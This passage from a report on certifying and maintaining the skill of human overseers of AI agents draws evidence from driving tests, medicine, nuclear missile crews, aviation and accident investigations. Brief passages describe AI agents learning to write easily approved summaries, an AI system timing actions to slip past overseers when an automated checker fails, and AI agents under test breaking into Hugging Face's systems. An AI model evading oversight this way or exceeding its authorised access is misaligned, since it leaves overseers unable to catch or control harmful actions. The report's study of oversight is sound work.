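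Gray and colleagues also looked at the doctors' ratings from their training programmes. Doctors with high overall ratings had a seven-day death rate 2.7 per cent higher than those with low ratings, but the difference could easily be due to chance, as the confidence interval ran from 5.2 per cent lower to 10.6 per cent higher. The ratings may therefore have had some small value, but probably less than the examination. This counts against schemes in which the people who train or employ overseers also judge their competence, as with the UK's certificates for algorithmic trading. Supervisors may be reluctant to give a colleague a low mark, or reward qualities that have little effect on patients.

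### New drivers

Since November 2002, learner drivers in the UK have had to take a hazard perception test, in which they watch short videos of a road and press a button when they see a hazard developing. They score more for responding early. The test is closer to AI oversight than most written tests are, because candidates have to notice for themselves that something is going wrong.

Wells and colleagues (2008) examined the test as part of a six-year study of learners, summarised in the Department for Transport's *Cohort II*. They began with 42,851 learners, surveyed more than 10,000 of them six months after they passed, and were still surveying just under 2,000 after three years. Drivers who did better on the test had fewer collisions, according to Helman, Weekley and Marino (2025), in *Validation of CGI hazard perception clips*. The Department for Transport warns that the associations in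 the study are not necessarily causal, and the drivers who kept answering surveys for three years may have been unusually careful.

In *Attempts at the Practical On-Road Driving Test and the Hazard Perception Test* (2011), Boufous, Ivers and colleagues studied 20,822 drivers aged 17 to 24 in New South Wales, Australia. Those who needed at least three attempts to pass the hazard perception test had a higher risk of crashing than those who passed first time. Raftery and Wundersitz add in *Literature Review on Hazard Perception Tests* (2026) that the test distinguished safer from less safe drivers only after two failures. All of these drivers held the same licence, so an insurer could not have seen the difference from the licence alone. A certifying body for AI overseers could tell deployers how many attempts a person had needed.

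In 2015 the UK began to replace the test's filmed clips with computer-generated ones, but for about ten years nobody checked whether the new clips still measured the skill. Helman and colleagues then tried 16 of them on 105 experienced drivers and 73 learners. The experienced drivers scored 55.6 out of 100 on average and the learners 48.3, which suggests that the new clips do measure the skill, although two of them did not give the expected results. Nobody has yet compared scores on the new clips with later collisions.

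### Trials that assigned training at random

Teaching people to pass the hazard perception test is fairly easy. TRL, the British transport research company that did much of the work to develop the test, reported that training during development raised learners' scores to about the level of experienced drivers. Wells and colleagues found that 96 per cent of candidates used preparation materials. If hazard perception training prevents crashes, drivers randomly chosen to be offered it should have fewer crashes than drivers who are not.

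*Driver2020* (Weekley, Helman and colleagues, 2024) tested this in Great Britain by randomly offering some learners three online modules of hazard perception training and offering a control group nothing. In the first year after passing their driving test, the 769 drivers in the training group who answered the surveys reported almost the same rate of collisions as the 925 in the control group. However, many learners offered the training never used it, so even a very good course would have had little effect on the group as a whole. The pandemic also cut the sample to less than half its planned size.

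The learners who completed at least one module needed 1.19 attempts on average to pass the theory examination, which includes the hazard perception test, compared with 1.37 for the control group. The trained learners may have been more diligent to begin with. Weekley and colleagues also report that these drivers broke the speed limit less often, but their published scores indicate the opposite (14.3 for the trained drivers and 11.4 for the others, where a higher score means more speeding), so that finding is best left aside.

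Raftery and Wundersitz describe a trial in California that gave young drivers one 40-minute session. Their test scores improved, but they had no fewer crashes overall. Trained men did crash less than untrained men, while trained women crashed slightly more than untrained women, a difference that could be due to chance. In a 2022 trial by Horswill and colleagues, drivers took a half-hour online session each week for six weeks, with videos of real crashes and exercises to try on the road. About eight weeks after the course, cameras in their cars recorded less speeding and heavy braking than in an untrained group.

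Higher scores after training may not mean that people have improved. In another experiment by Horswill and colleagues, students who had received no training responded 0.12 seconds faster when they retook a hazard perception test an hour later, presumably because they had got used to it. Raftery and Wundersitz conclude that if training makes people more likely to pass but no safer, training those who fail could be counterproductive, because unsafe drivers would then get licences.

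The driving trials show that better scores after a course are weak evidence of better work, even when untrained people's scores predict their work well. Crashes are also so rare that a trial can easily miss a real benefit, and a trial that counted serious incidents with AI agents would have the same problem. A deployer would learn more by counting hits and false alarms on staged failures, because it can stage as many as it likes.

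A deployer could also separate the effect of training from that of selection by testing all its new overseers on arrival, giving the course to a random half, and then staging failures in everyone's live work. If first-day scores predicted later performance and the course made no difference, the test would be identifying able people. If the trained half did better at work, the course would have taught them something. Comparing people within one company would rule out differences between employers, as it did in the studies of screeners and doctors.

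### Cheating at Malmstrom

When people's careers depend on a test, they have a reason to cheat. At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, for example, one of three US bases for intercontinental nuclear missiles, launch officers took monthly knowledge tests with a pass mark of 90 per cent, according to an Air Force report (Raatz 2014). In January 2014 the Air Force announced that it suspected 92 of them of cheating, or of knowing about it and keeping quiet.

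Its investigation found that 79 officers had behaved unacceptably, according to Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired*. Twenty-eight both sent and received answers, and 30 received information about a test. Others only sent answers or asked for them, and five knew and said nothing. The group shared answers from November 2011 to November 2013.

Most of these officers probably didn't need help to pass. After the scandal broke, 472 officers across the missile force retook the examination and 95.6 per cent passed, in line with past averages, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam*. They may have studied harder than usual. Deborah Lee James, the Secretary of the Air Force, pointed to the pressure to score 100 per cent when the standard was 90. She said that in some cases test scores alone had decided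 who was promoted, which she considered inappropriate, and announced major changes to testing and training.

A test designed to show whether people know enough is a poor way to rank those who pass. At Malmstrom, the difference between 94 and 100 per cent could decide a promotion, although it may come down to two or three questions. An AI certifying body could avoid some of the pressure for high scores by reporting only a pass or a fail, but employers would then lose the scores themselves, which seem to be useful in the case of doctors.

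Training and command arrangements also made cheating easier. The Observer-Reporter newspaper says investigators found evidence that instructors at the base where officers first trained had "conditioned" them to "expect help on tests". PBS reports that the leaders who lost their posts included the commander of the group that oversaw both the launch squadrons and the unit that tested them. That commander was therefore responsible for both the crews' results and the tests. None of the ten leaders who were removed or resigned had taken part in the cheating.

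AI overseers could share answers just as easily. Those who sit together will soon tell each other that this month's staged failure is a changed delivery date. Raftery and Wundersitz recommend drawing each driving test at random from a large pool of items and making people wait before a retake, and both measures would suit simulators. Overseers can also game a test without cheating. If their bonus depends only on how many staged failures they catch, the easiest way to earn it is to intervene more often, whether or not something is wrong, so the score has to include false alarms.

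### How many staged failures a test needs

Even an honest candidate can pass by luck. Suppose that competent overseers should catch at least 80 per cent of faults, and that an examiner stages 10 failures and sets the pass mark at 8. If each failure is equally hard to catch and the candidate catches a share p of them in the long run, the chance of passing is

10!/(8! × 2!) × p⁸(1 − p)² + 10 × p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰

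The three terms are the chances of catching exactly 8, 9 and 10 faults. For someone who catches 75 per cent of faults, they are 0.282, 0.188 and 0.056, which add up to 0.526. This person falls short of the standard but passes about 53 per cent of the time. With 40 staged failures and a pass mark of 32, the same person would pass about 30 per cent of the time.

| Share of faults the candidate really catches | Chance of catching at least 8 of 10 | Chance of catching at least 32 of 40 |
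|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 38% | 11% |
| 75% | 53% | 30% |
| 80% | 68% | 59% |
| 90% | 93% | 98% |

The longer test is much better at keeping out people far below the standard. One in six candidates who catch only 60 per cent of faults would pass a test with 10 staged failures, but fewer than one in a hundred would pass one with 40. Very good candidates are also slightly more likely to pass the longer test. But three in ten of those who catch 75 per cent would still pass it. To cut that to one in twenty with the same pass mark of 80 per cent, the examiner would need more than 200 staged failures.

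Retakes undo much of the benefit of a longer test. Given three attempts, a candidate who catches 75 per cent of faults has an 89 per cent chance of passing the short test at least once and a 66 per cent chance of passing the long one. Queensland and Tasmania let learners retake the hazard perception test as often as they like with no waiting period, according to Raftery and Wundersitz. An examiner could avoid this problem by combining the results of all attempts instead of counting only the best.

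An examination with 40 failures takes 3 hours and 20 minutes if one action in 20 is faulty and the candidate has 15 seconds for each action, compared with 50 minutes for an examination with ten failures. It also needs a separate limit on false alarms. If the certifying body wants to know whether a person can catch each of five types of failure, it has only eight examples of each type, so it faces the same problem as with the short test.

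Figures from airports support the same conclusion. Buser and colleagues calculated how many inserted images it takes to tell stronger screeners from weaker ones. A screener had to see 214 images on average for a reliability of 0.8, the minimum they recommend when the result has consequences for the individual. The number rose from 159 in the first half-year to 324 in the last, probably because hit rates had climbed towards 100 per cent and left little difference between screeners to measure. Hit rates may have risen because training improved or because screeners came to recognise the images. In the last half-year, 82 per cent of screeners saw too few images for a score that reliable.

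An examination could not easily include 214 staged failures, but they can be spread over live work. A supervisor who handles 100 chats a day, 3 of them with a staged failure, would reach that number in about 71 working days. The number needed for AI overseers would depend on how much they differ from one another and how hard the failures are. A certifying body could first exclude clearly unsuitable candidates with a simulator examination of about 40 failures, then give the rest a provisional certificate and confirm it after a few months of staged failures at work.

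## Loss of skill and changes to the system after certification

Even a long examination shows only how well a person oversaw one version of a system at the time of the test. The person may later lose skill, perhaps because the AI now does the work they used to practise on. The deployer may also install a new version that makes different mistakes. In either case the certificate still looks valid, although nobody knows whether its holder would pass again.

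### Doctors who work with AI

The best-known evidence that routine use of AI might weaken people's own performance comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and used it only on randomly chosen days.

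In the three months before the doctors got the software, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, on days without the software, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients. The fall of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

But the study had no comparison centres without AI, and the centres' workload rose at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more people from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many examinations as before. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come, or how long the doctors spent looking. On days with the software, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, also below the original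 28.4 per cent, though that gap could be chance. A loss of skill that the software partly offset would produce this pattern, but so would busier doctors or patients with fewer adenomas.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost skill. They had 28 years of experience on average and still did at least 648 unaided examinations in those three months, so they were hardly out of practice. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused when working without the software. A refresher course on adenomas would not help much with that, and a test might not detect it, because people pay attention when they know they are being tested.

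A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who had used AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

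| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's performance changed significantly from start to end. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by then, while the Polish ones were still using it on other days, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may wear off. Their trial could also have missed a real loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23 per cent.

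A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found that doctors' detection without AI did not decline. An editorial titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomed the finding. But doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide some harm from the software.

In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) point out that doctors who look less hard for growths may be using the time for something else, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate audits of doctors' performance with and without it. A body that certifies AI overseers could similarly report two scores for each, one with the usual automated flags and one without.

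### Pilots and recent practice

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer. According to Gan and Gan, Casner and colleagues (2014) found that pilots who relied on it had kept their ability to control the aircraft better than they had kept the cognitive skills that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position. An older review of many kinds of task also found that people who stopped practising lost cognitive skills faster than physical ones. Overseeing an AI agent is almost entirely cognitive, so overseers may lose more of their skill than pilots do.

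Gan and Gan also describe a study by Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), who had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand. Recent flying practice predicted their performance better than total experience or time since flight school. The study did not assign pilots to practise more or less, so other differences between them may explain some of the link. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that a long career can replace recent practice.

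In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the FAA was not in a good position to determine how often pilots did so. An AI deployer should find manual practice easier to track, because its software can record every chat that a supervisor handles without the agent.

### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

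Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseers lose skill as agents take over more of the work. An overseer has to know the task, question plausible claims and follow what the agent is doing. People acquire and keep these abilities by doing the work themselves, including looking for evidence and weighing different explanations. The more of this work an agent does, the less the overseer practises, and a beginner may never learn to do it. A less skilled overseer then approves more actions without properly examining them. If the developer treats those approvals as a sign of success and trains the next version on them, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve, which makes oversight even harder.

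The steps are all plausible, but the evidence for them is uneven. Much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite shows that people rely too heavily on AI, for example because they mistake fluent writing for accuracy. People could do this as much on their first day as after a year. Mitchell and colleagues also cite people's own reports of fading attention, and an experiment that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Little of this evidence follows the same overseers over time, which would be needed to show a decline.

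They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. These points show that adapting will be harder, but they don't rule it out. The experienced Claude Code users who approve fewer steps but interrupt more may already be adapting.

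Overseers lose more practice as the agent takes over more of the work. The Taobao supervisors still handled more than nine in ten chats themselves, so they had plenty of practice dealing with customers, but they would have little if the agent handled nine in ten. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly work without AI and be tested with planted errors. Overseers who miss the errors would get a break, a different task or more training. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this testing is a form of surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff for other purposes, which would give overseers a reason to game the test.

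### A model of how much skill to keep

Gan and Gan's model shows how an employer could end up with weak overseers without being careless. Its numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real workforce. The central equation is simple:

future capability = surviving current capability + newly effective practice and training

They measure capability by squaring d′, the measure of sensitivity, and subtracting 0.25, which is what untrained people score in their illustration. The overseer works alongside an automated checker, such as the algorithm that flags chats on Taobao. If the two draw on independent evidence, their contributions add up:

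d′² = 0.25 + human capability + the checker's contribution

The next table uses this formula to show how many faults an overseer and a checker catch together when they wrongly stop 5 per cent of sound actions.

| Checker | Human capability of 0 | Human capability of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Not working | 13% | 44% |
| Weak (contributes 2.25) | 47% | 68% |
| Strong (contributes 16) | 99.1% | 99.6% |

Human skill greatly increases the share of errors caught when the checker is weak, but barely changes it when the checker is strong. An employer with a strong checker therefore has little reason to pay for practice while the checker works, and the loss of skill only becomes visible when the checker fails. In Gan and Gan's illustration, an organisation with the weakest of three checkers keeps all its routine practice. It catches 86.8 per cent of errors while the checker works and 75.0 per cent when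 the checker first fails. An organisation with the strongest checker keeps no practice, and its catch rate falls from 99.3 per cent to 21.5 per cent when the checker first fails. Retraining reduces the gap between the two organisations to 6 points after ten periods.

The strong checker is still better on average. Over many working and failed periods, the organisation that has it misses 8.8 per cent of errors, compared with 15.0 per cent for the one with the weak checker. But an attacker, or an AI system trying to get something past its overseers, would aim to act during a failed period.

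The result also depends on people and checkers being substitutes. Some tools need an expert to interpret them, which makes expertise more valuable and would give employers a reason to keep training. When a checker fails, the employer can limit the damage at once by telling overseers to intervene on weaker evidence. In the illustration, letting the false-alarm rate rise from 5 to 20 per cent raises the detection rate in the most exposed organisation from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent.

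Retraining after a failure takes time, so overseers need some skill in reserve. Suppose the job requires a skill level of 1, people lose 10 per cent of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to have an effect. Someone who has a level of 1 in the first period falls to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729 before the training helps. To still have 1 in the fourth period, they must start at 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.372. The reserve could be smaller if handling cases by hand during the failure restored some skill, or if trained colleagues could arrive sooner.

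A certifying body could use the same arithmetic to decide how long a certificate should last without practice. Suppose candidates must catch 80 per cent of faults to pass, with 5 per cent false alarms, and the employer can tolerate a fall to 60 per cent. These levels correspond to capabilities of about 5.9 and 3.4. If capability falls by 10 per cent a month, a candidate who barely passed would reach the lower limit between the fifth and sixth months, so a one-year certificate would last far too long.

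The 10 per cent rate is invented, and the real rate would be hard to measure. According to Gan and Gan, a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases gives d′ with a standard error of about 0.25, which is too imprecise to detect one period's loss in a single overseer. A certifying body would have to test overseers at longer intervals or pool results from many of them.

### Rules on recent practice

Regulators of reactors and airlines have adopted recent-practice rules without waiting for such measurements. These rules require licence holders to have done the job recently in order to continue. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Operators' Licenses* (1987) requires a US reactor operator to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter. Operators who fall short must complete at least 40 hours of shift work under a licensed colleague's direction, including a full tour of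 the plant, before they return. Gan and Gan report that a US airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the previous 90 days.

These rules are easy to enforce, but they measure activity rather than skill. An operator can work seven quiet shifts without diagnosing a single fault, and three landings do little for a pilot's ability to navigate without the automation. The reactor rules partly address this by requiring requalification. Under the standard programme, operators practise serious events, such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, every year and other events every two years, using a simulator where necessary. The NRC may approve a different programme if the plant owner bases it on a job analysis.

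A minimum number of hours would be even less informative for AI overseers. At 100 chats a day and one serious error in 2,000 chats, a supervisor would see only about three such errors in a quarter. A better rule would require supervisors to handle a minimum number of faults, most of them staged, and to review some cases without the automated flags. Gan and Gan suggest adding a periodic unaided test and, as for reactor operators, a supervised return to duty for those who fall below the minimum. Simulator sessions could provide much of this practice, as long as the simulated faults resemble those of the current system.

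The European endoscopy society's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* covers how doctors should acquire competence with AI tools and how they should maintain it.

### When a new version should void a certificate

A reactor operator's licence ends when the operator leaves the employer. It remains valid when the owner modifies the plant, but the standard programme requires the owner to keep operators informed of changes to the design and procedures. This works because reactors change slowly and engineers know what they have altered.

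Airliners change more often, and aviation regulators match the extra training to the change. Pilots of large aircraft need a qualification for each type, but a type can have several variants. When a manufacturer introduces a new variant, the FAA decides how much additional training pilots of the existing one need, on a scale from A to E. At level A they can read about the differences on their own, while level E requires practice in a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. The FAA's evaluation can include having pilots who know only the old variant fly the new one without extra training. Manufacturers have a commercial interest in a low level, which mattered in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX.

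The graded response would suit AI systems well. Voiding every certificate at every update would keep overseers constantly retraining, and many updates probably make no difference to their work. But even the developer cannot list every difference between two language models, because it does not know everything that training has changed. The test with pilots who know only the old variant is therefore more useful to copy than the list of differences.

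Some changes to a system should require its overseers to take a new test, regardless of how the model behaves. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents that run computer networks, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) define an agent's level of autonomy by the tools it can use to read information, the tools it can use to change things, and the checks it cannot bypass. They propose this definition for controlling agents rather than certifying people, but it also describes what an overseer has to watch. If an agent that used to recommend refunds can now issue them, or no longer needs approval for large ones, its supervisors have a different job even if the model is the same.

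For all other updates, the trigger could be a fall in the share of staged failures that overseers catch. Before release, the deployer would ask 20 certified overseers to supervise the new version in a simulator without extra training. Each would face 400 actions, including 20 staged failures, which would take 100 minutes at 15 seconds per action. If they caught 80 per cent of failures with the old version, the deployer could suspend certificates for the new version if the group now caught fewer than 300 of its 400 staged failures, or 75 per cent. If the true detection rate were still 80 per cent, this would happen by chance about once in 200 updates. If it had fallen to 70 per cent, the rule would detect the fall about 98 times in 100. These odds assume that all the failures and overseers are alike. Real differences would make the test less reliable, so the deployer might need more overseers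 and more staged failures.

The rule should not be used to decide whether an individual overseer keeps a certificate, because 20 failures are too few to judge one person. That decision requires the longer record from live work.

The staged failures must include mistakes that the new version actually makes. If the deployer reused the old ones, overseers might catch as many as before and still miss everything new. It should keep some old failures in the test, however, because they help to show what has gone wrong. Overseers who catch the old failures and miss the new ones need to learn about the new version, while those who miss both may have lost skill. Staged failures in live work can separate the causes further:

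| What the results show | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's sensitivity falls just after an update | The new version fails in different ways | Train everyone on the new faults and retest |
| One person's sensitivity falls and colleagues' does not | That person has lost skill or attention | Supervised practice, then a retest |
| Everyone's sensitivity falls slowly, with no update | Too little practice, or customers' requests have changed | More work without the AI |
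| Hits and false alarms both fall, but sensitivity does not | Overseers have become less ready to object | Tell them the current error rate and the harm from a miss |

An update that improves an agent can also invalidate its overseers' certificates. A stronger model may make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot, so overseers could catch a smaller share of them even if their skills haven't declined. More training may then help little. If so, the deployer could restore an approval step, remove the agent's access to the tools that do the most harm when misused, or keep the old version for the work that most needs a competent overseer. It should not lower the pass mark to keep its staff certified.

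## What accident investigations say about overseers' training

After a serious accident, investigators reconstruct what the people watching the system had learned, what they could see and what they did. Their reports are among the few sources of evidence on how trained people behave when a real system fails. The reactor operators at Three Mile Island and the operator of Uber's test car in Tempe had all passed the tests for their jobs, so a lack of certification doesn't explain either accident.

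### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and cooling water began to escape. The operators thought the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny agreed with other investigators that the event would have been fairly minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. But its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* (1979) rejected operator error as the fundamental cause.

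The Kemeny Commission's report on the 1979 Three Mile Island accident called the operators' training "greatly deficient". The training may have been good enough for normal operation, but it paid too little attention to serious accidents. Metropolitan Edison, which ran the plant, hired the reactor's supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, to do part of the training on a simulator. The simulator could not reproduce what confused the operators in the accident, when pressure in the system fell while the water level rose in the pressurizer, a tank they used to judge how much water the system held. The sessions also did not prepare them for several failures at once. The supplier's instructors did not know the plant's exact procedures, and at both companies the people who understood the reactor best had little contact with the trainers.

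The examinations had revealed none of this. The training met the NRC's standard, and candidates from Three Mile Island scored above the national average on the NRC's licensing examinations and operating tests. A candidate could fail the section on emergency procedures and still pass if their average across all sections was high enough. An examination for AI overseers would have the same weakness if it reported a single hit rate for all faults, because someone who never noticed a privacy leak could still score well by catching wrong refunds. A minimum score for each type of fault would prevent this, but the examiner would need many more staged failures.

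Better training would probably have changed the outcome at Three Mile Island. In a similar earlier accident, operators had also turned off the emergency cooling by mistake. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox noticed, and 13 months before Three Mile Island he urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but it sent none. His warning matters as evidence because he gave it without the benefit of hindsight.

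Even well-trained operators would have had to recognise the pattern while more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The commission found the relevant procedures very confusing, and no instrument showed directly that the cooling water was turning to steam. A better display might have helped as much as better training. The GAO, Congress's auditor, later compared eight investigations in *Three Mile Island* (1980). It found that most investigators blamed a combination of faulty equipment, poor design, and inadequate procedures and training, and that the NRC had known about many of these deficiencies for some time.

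The reforms dealt with all of these problems at about the same time. NRC examiners now stage several failures in a row on a simulator, and the industry set up its own body to evaluate training. Plant owners also rewrote their emergency procedures and improved their control rooms. It is therefore hard to say how much the new training contributed to later safety.

The commission's criticism of the simulator applies to any simulator that presents only failures its programmers have thought of. A copy of a real AI agent can also fail in ways nobody planned, but trainers can tell a trainee about a missed failure only if they noticed it themselves.

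### Patriot missile crews

The US Army's Patriot system uses radar to find hostile aircraft and missiles, and launches missiles to shoot them down. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only when an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, and the crew have very little time to do so. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18.

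*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes both incidents. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, and the Army asked his laboratory to find out what had gone wrong. The system classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the rules allowed the crew to fire at such a missile in self-defence.

Commanders then wanted an additional check before any launch, so they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Later, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order caused the first available launcher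 to fire. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the missile homed in on the F-18.

The standby rule was supposed to give people more control, but it also turned an order to prepare into an order to fire. A certificate the officer had earned before the change could not have shown that he understood this effect. AI deployers create a similar risk when they add an approval step or move a stop button without letting overseers practise with the change.

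In Hawley's view, the crews did what their training had taught them. The training was too short, and it focused on certifying people quickly so they could join the crew rotation. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training's emphasis on "rote drills" over critical thinking, and trainers judged crews by whether they carried out the procedures. Patriot's automatic mode had seemed to do well in the 1991 Gulf War, and afterwards the Army had come to trust the system more and had reduced its crews' training and experience.

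Hawley warned the Army in writing about the automatic mode in 1992, 11 years before the incidents, without result. He is therefore not a neutral witness, but his warning was not hindsight. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) report in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also wanted changes and recommended that crews train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". They argue that crew drills prepare people for routine operations, and that crews need further training to cope when the system doesn't work as it should. The Delft experiment, in which unpredictable practice helped pilots handle a new combination of failures, gives this argument some support.

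The Army adopted part of the advice. By 2017, trainees were practising incidents like those of 2003 and learning to question how the system had classified a target. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a desktop course in complex firing decisions that Army researchers developed for less experienced crew members. However, Hawley reports that overall training time had hardly increased and soldiers still moved to other jobs before becoming proficient. Crews testing new software still had similar incidents, particularly when events departed from the script. They may have learned to handle the 2003 incidents without getting much better at handling new ones.

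Training might well have saved the F-18, since an officer who had practised with the standby rule would have been more likely to remember what his order would do. It is less clear that training would have saved the Tornado, because the system had misidentified the aircraft and the crew had little time to discover the error. Hawley is no longer sure what training would be adequate for this job. He thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, and he would use a high level of automation only where the situation requires it, such as an attack by many ballistic missiles at once.

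These incidents also bear on a proposal, made in a TIME opinion article, to regulate the use of AI as the military regulates the use of weapons. The article says that, depending on the task, service members must complete courses, apprenticeships and oral examinations before they may fire a weapon or drive a ship, and it suggests similar qualifications for people who use powerful AI systems. But Patriot crews also had to qualify before they joined the rotation, mainly by showing that they could perform the drills.

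### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's operator was in the driver's seat to watch the road and the system, and to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes in detail how Uber had trained and supervised the operator.

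The training programme lasted three weeks. Trainees learned the system's limitations and practised on a closed course with motorised dummies as pedestrians, some of which crossed outside a crosswalk. They had to pass a written test and a driving test before a mentor took them onto public roads. The operator had since completed this route 73 times with the system in control and had received an award for her performance. The NTSB concluded that her driving experience and her knowledge of the system were not factors in the crash.

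During the trip, the operator's phone was streaming a television show. Video from inside the car shows that she looked down about six seconds before the impact and did not look up until about one second before it. The driving system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as one. It determined 1.2 seconds before the impact that a collision was imminent, but did not brake hard. Uber had designed it to rely on the operator when braking could only reduce the force of a crash. The NTSB judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

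More training of the same kind would probably not have changed the outcome. The operator had practised for almost exactly this situation, but the practice could help only if she was looking at the road. Examiners can learn little from a driving test, or from a reactor operator's simulator test, about where the person will be looking on a quiet evening nine months into the job.

Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat to monitor the car's path and record unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but managers seldom checked the recordings unless someone reported a possible violation. In the 11 months to February 2018, those checks identified 18 trained operators who had broken the company's phone rules. Uber retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. The NTSB found no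 evidence that anyone had ever looked at this operator's recordings.

The NTSB named the Uber operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Visual Expert calls the probable-cause finding surprising because the NTSB accepts that people are very poor at such monitoring. The objection has some force, since a company that gives people a task they do badly should expect them to fail. But the operator was streaming a television show, which goes well beyond a lapse of attention, and most operators may not have done anything similar.

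Uber later put a second person back in the car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and introduced annual recertification. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. The NTSB thought the second person and the live monitoring began to address the oversight failures. In the experiment by Skitka and colleagues, people working in pairs made as many automation errors as people working alone, so a second person may help less than expected. However, a colleague in the next seat might at least discourage the person in the driver's seat from watching television.

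Changes to the car might have done more than any of this. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. In simulations of 20 ways the pedestrian might have moved, that braking alone avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. This is good evidence for redesigning the system rather than certifying the person watching it.

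### A remote assistant in Austin

In a more recent case, on 12 January 2026, a driverless car run by Waymo, a robotaxi company, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended its stop arms, so the law required traffic to wait. The car's system prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt.

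These facts come from the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The investigators have not determined the probable cause, and they do not mention the assistant's training in the account. Training could plausibly have helped if the lights were clearly visible on the assistant's screen, but much less if the picture was poor or the assistant had only a moment to answer. Four other vehicles had already passed the bus, which may have made it look as if traffic could proceed, though this is a guess.

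The car was right to stop, and a person then told it to go. Exams for such overseers should therefore include cases where the system is right to be cautious, to see whether the candidate overrules it. But better assistants alone would not solve Waymo's problem with school buses. The Austin school district has counted at least 19 violations by the company's cars, according to the trade publication School Bus Fleet, and Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software.

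### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had not intended this. The people in a position to notice were its security and research staff, who had other work and relied largely on automated alerts. Most of the dates below come from a technical report OpenAI published in August.

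| Date | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|
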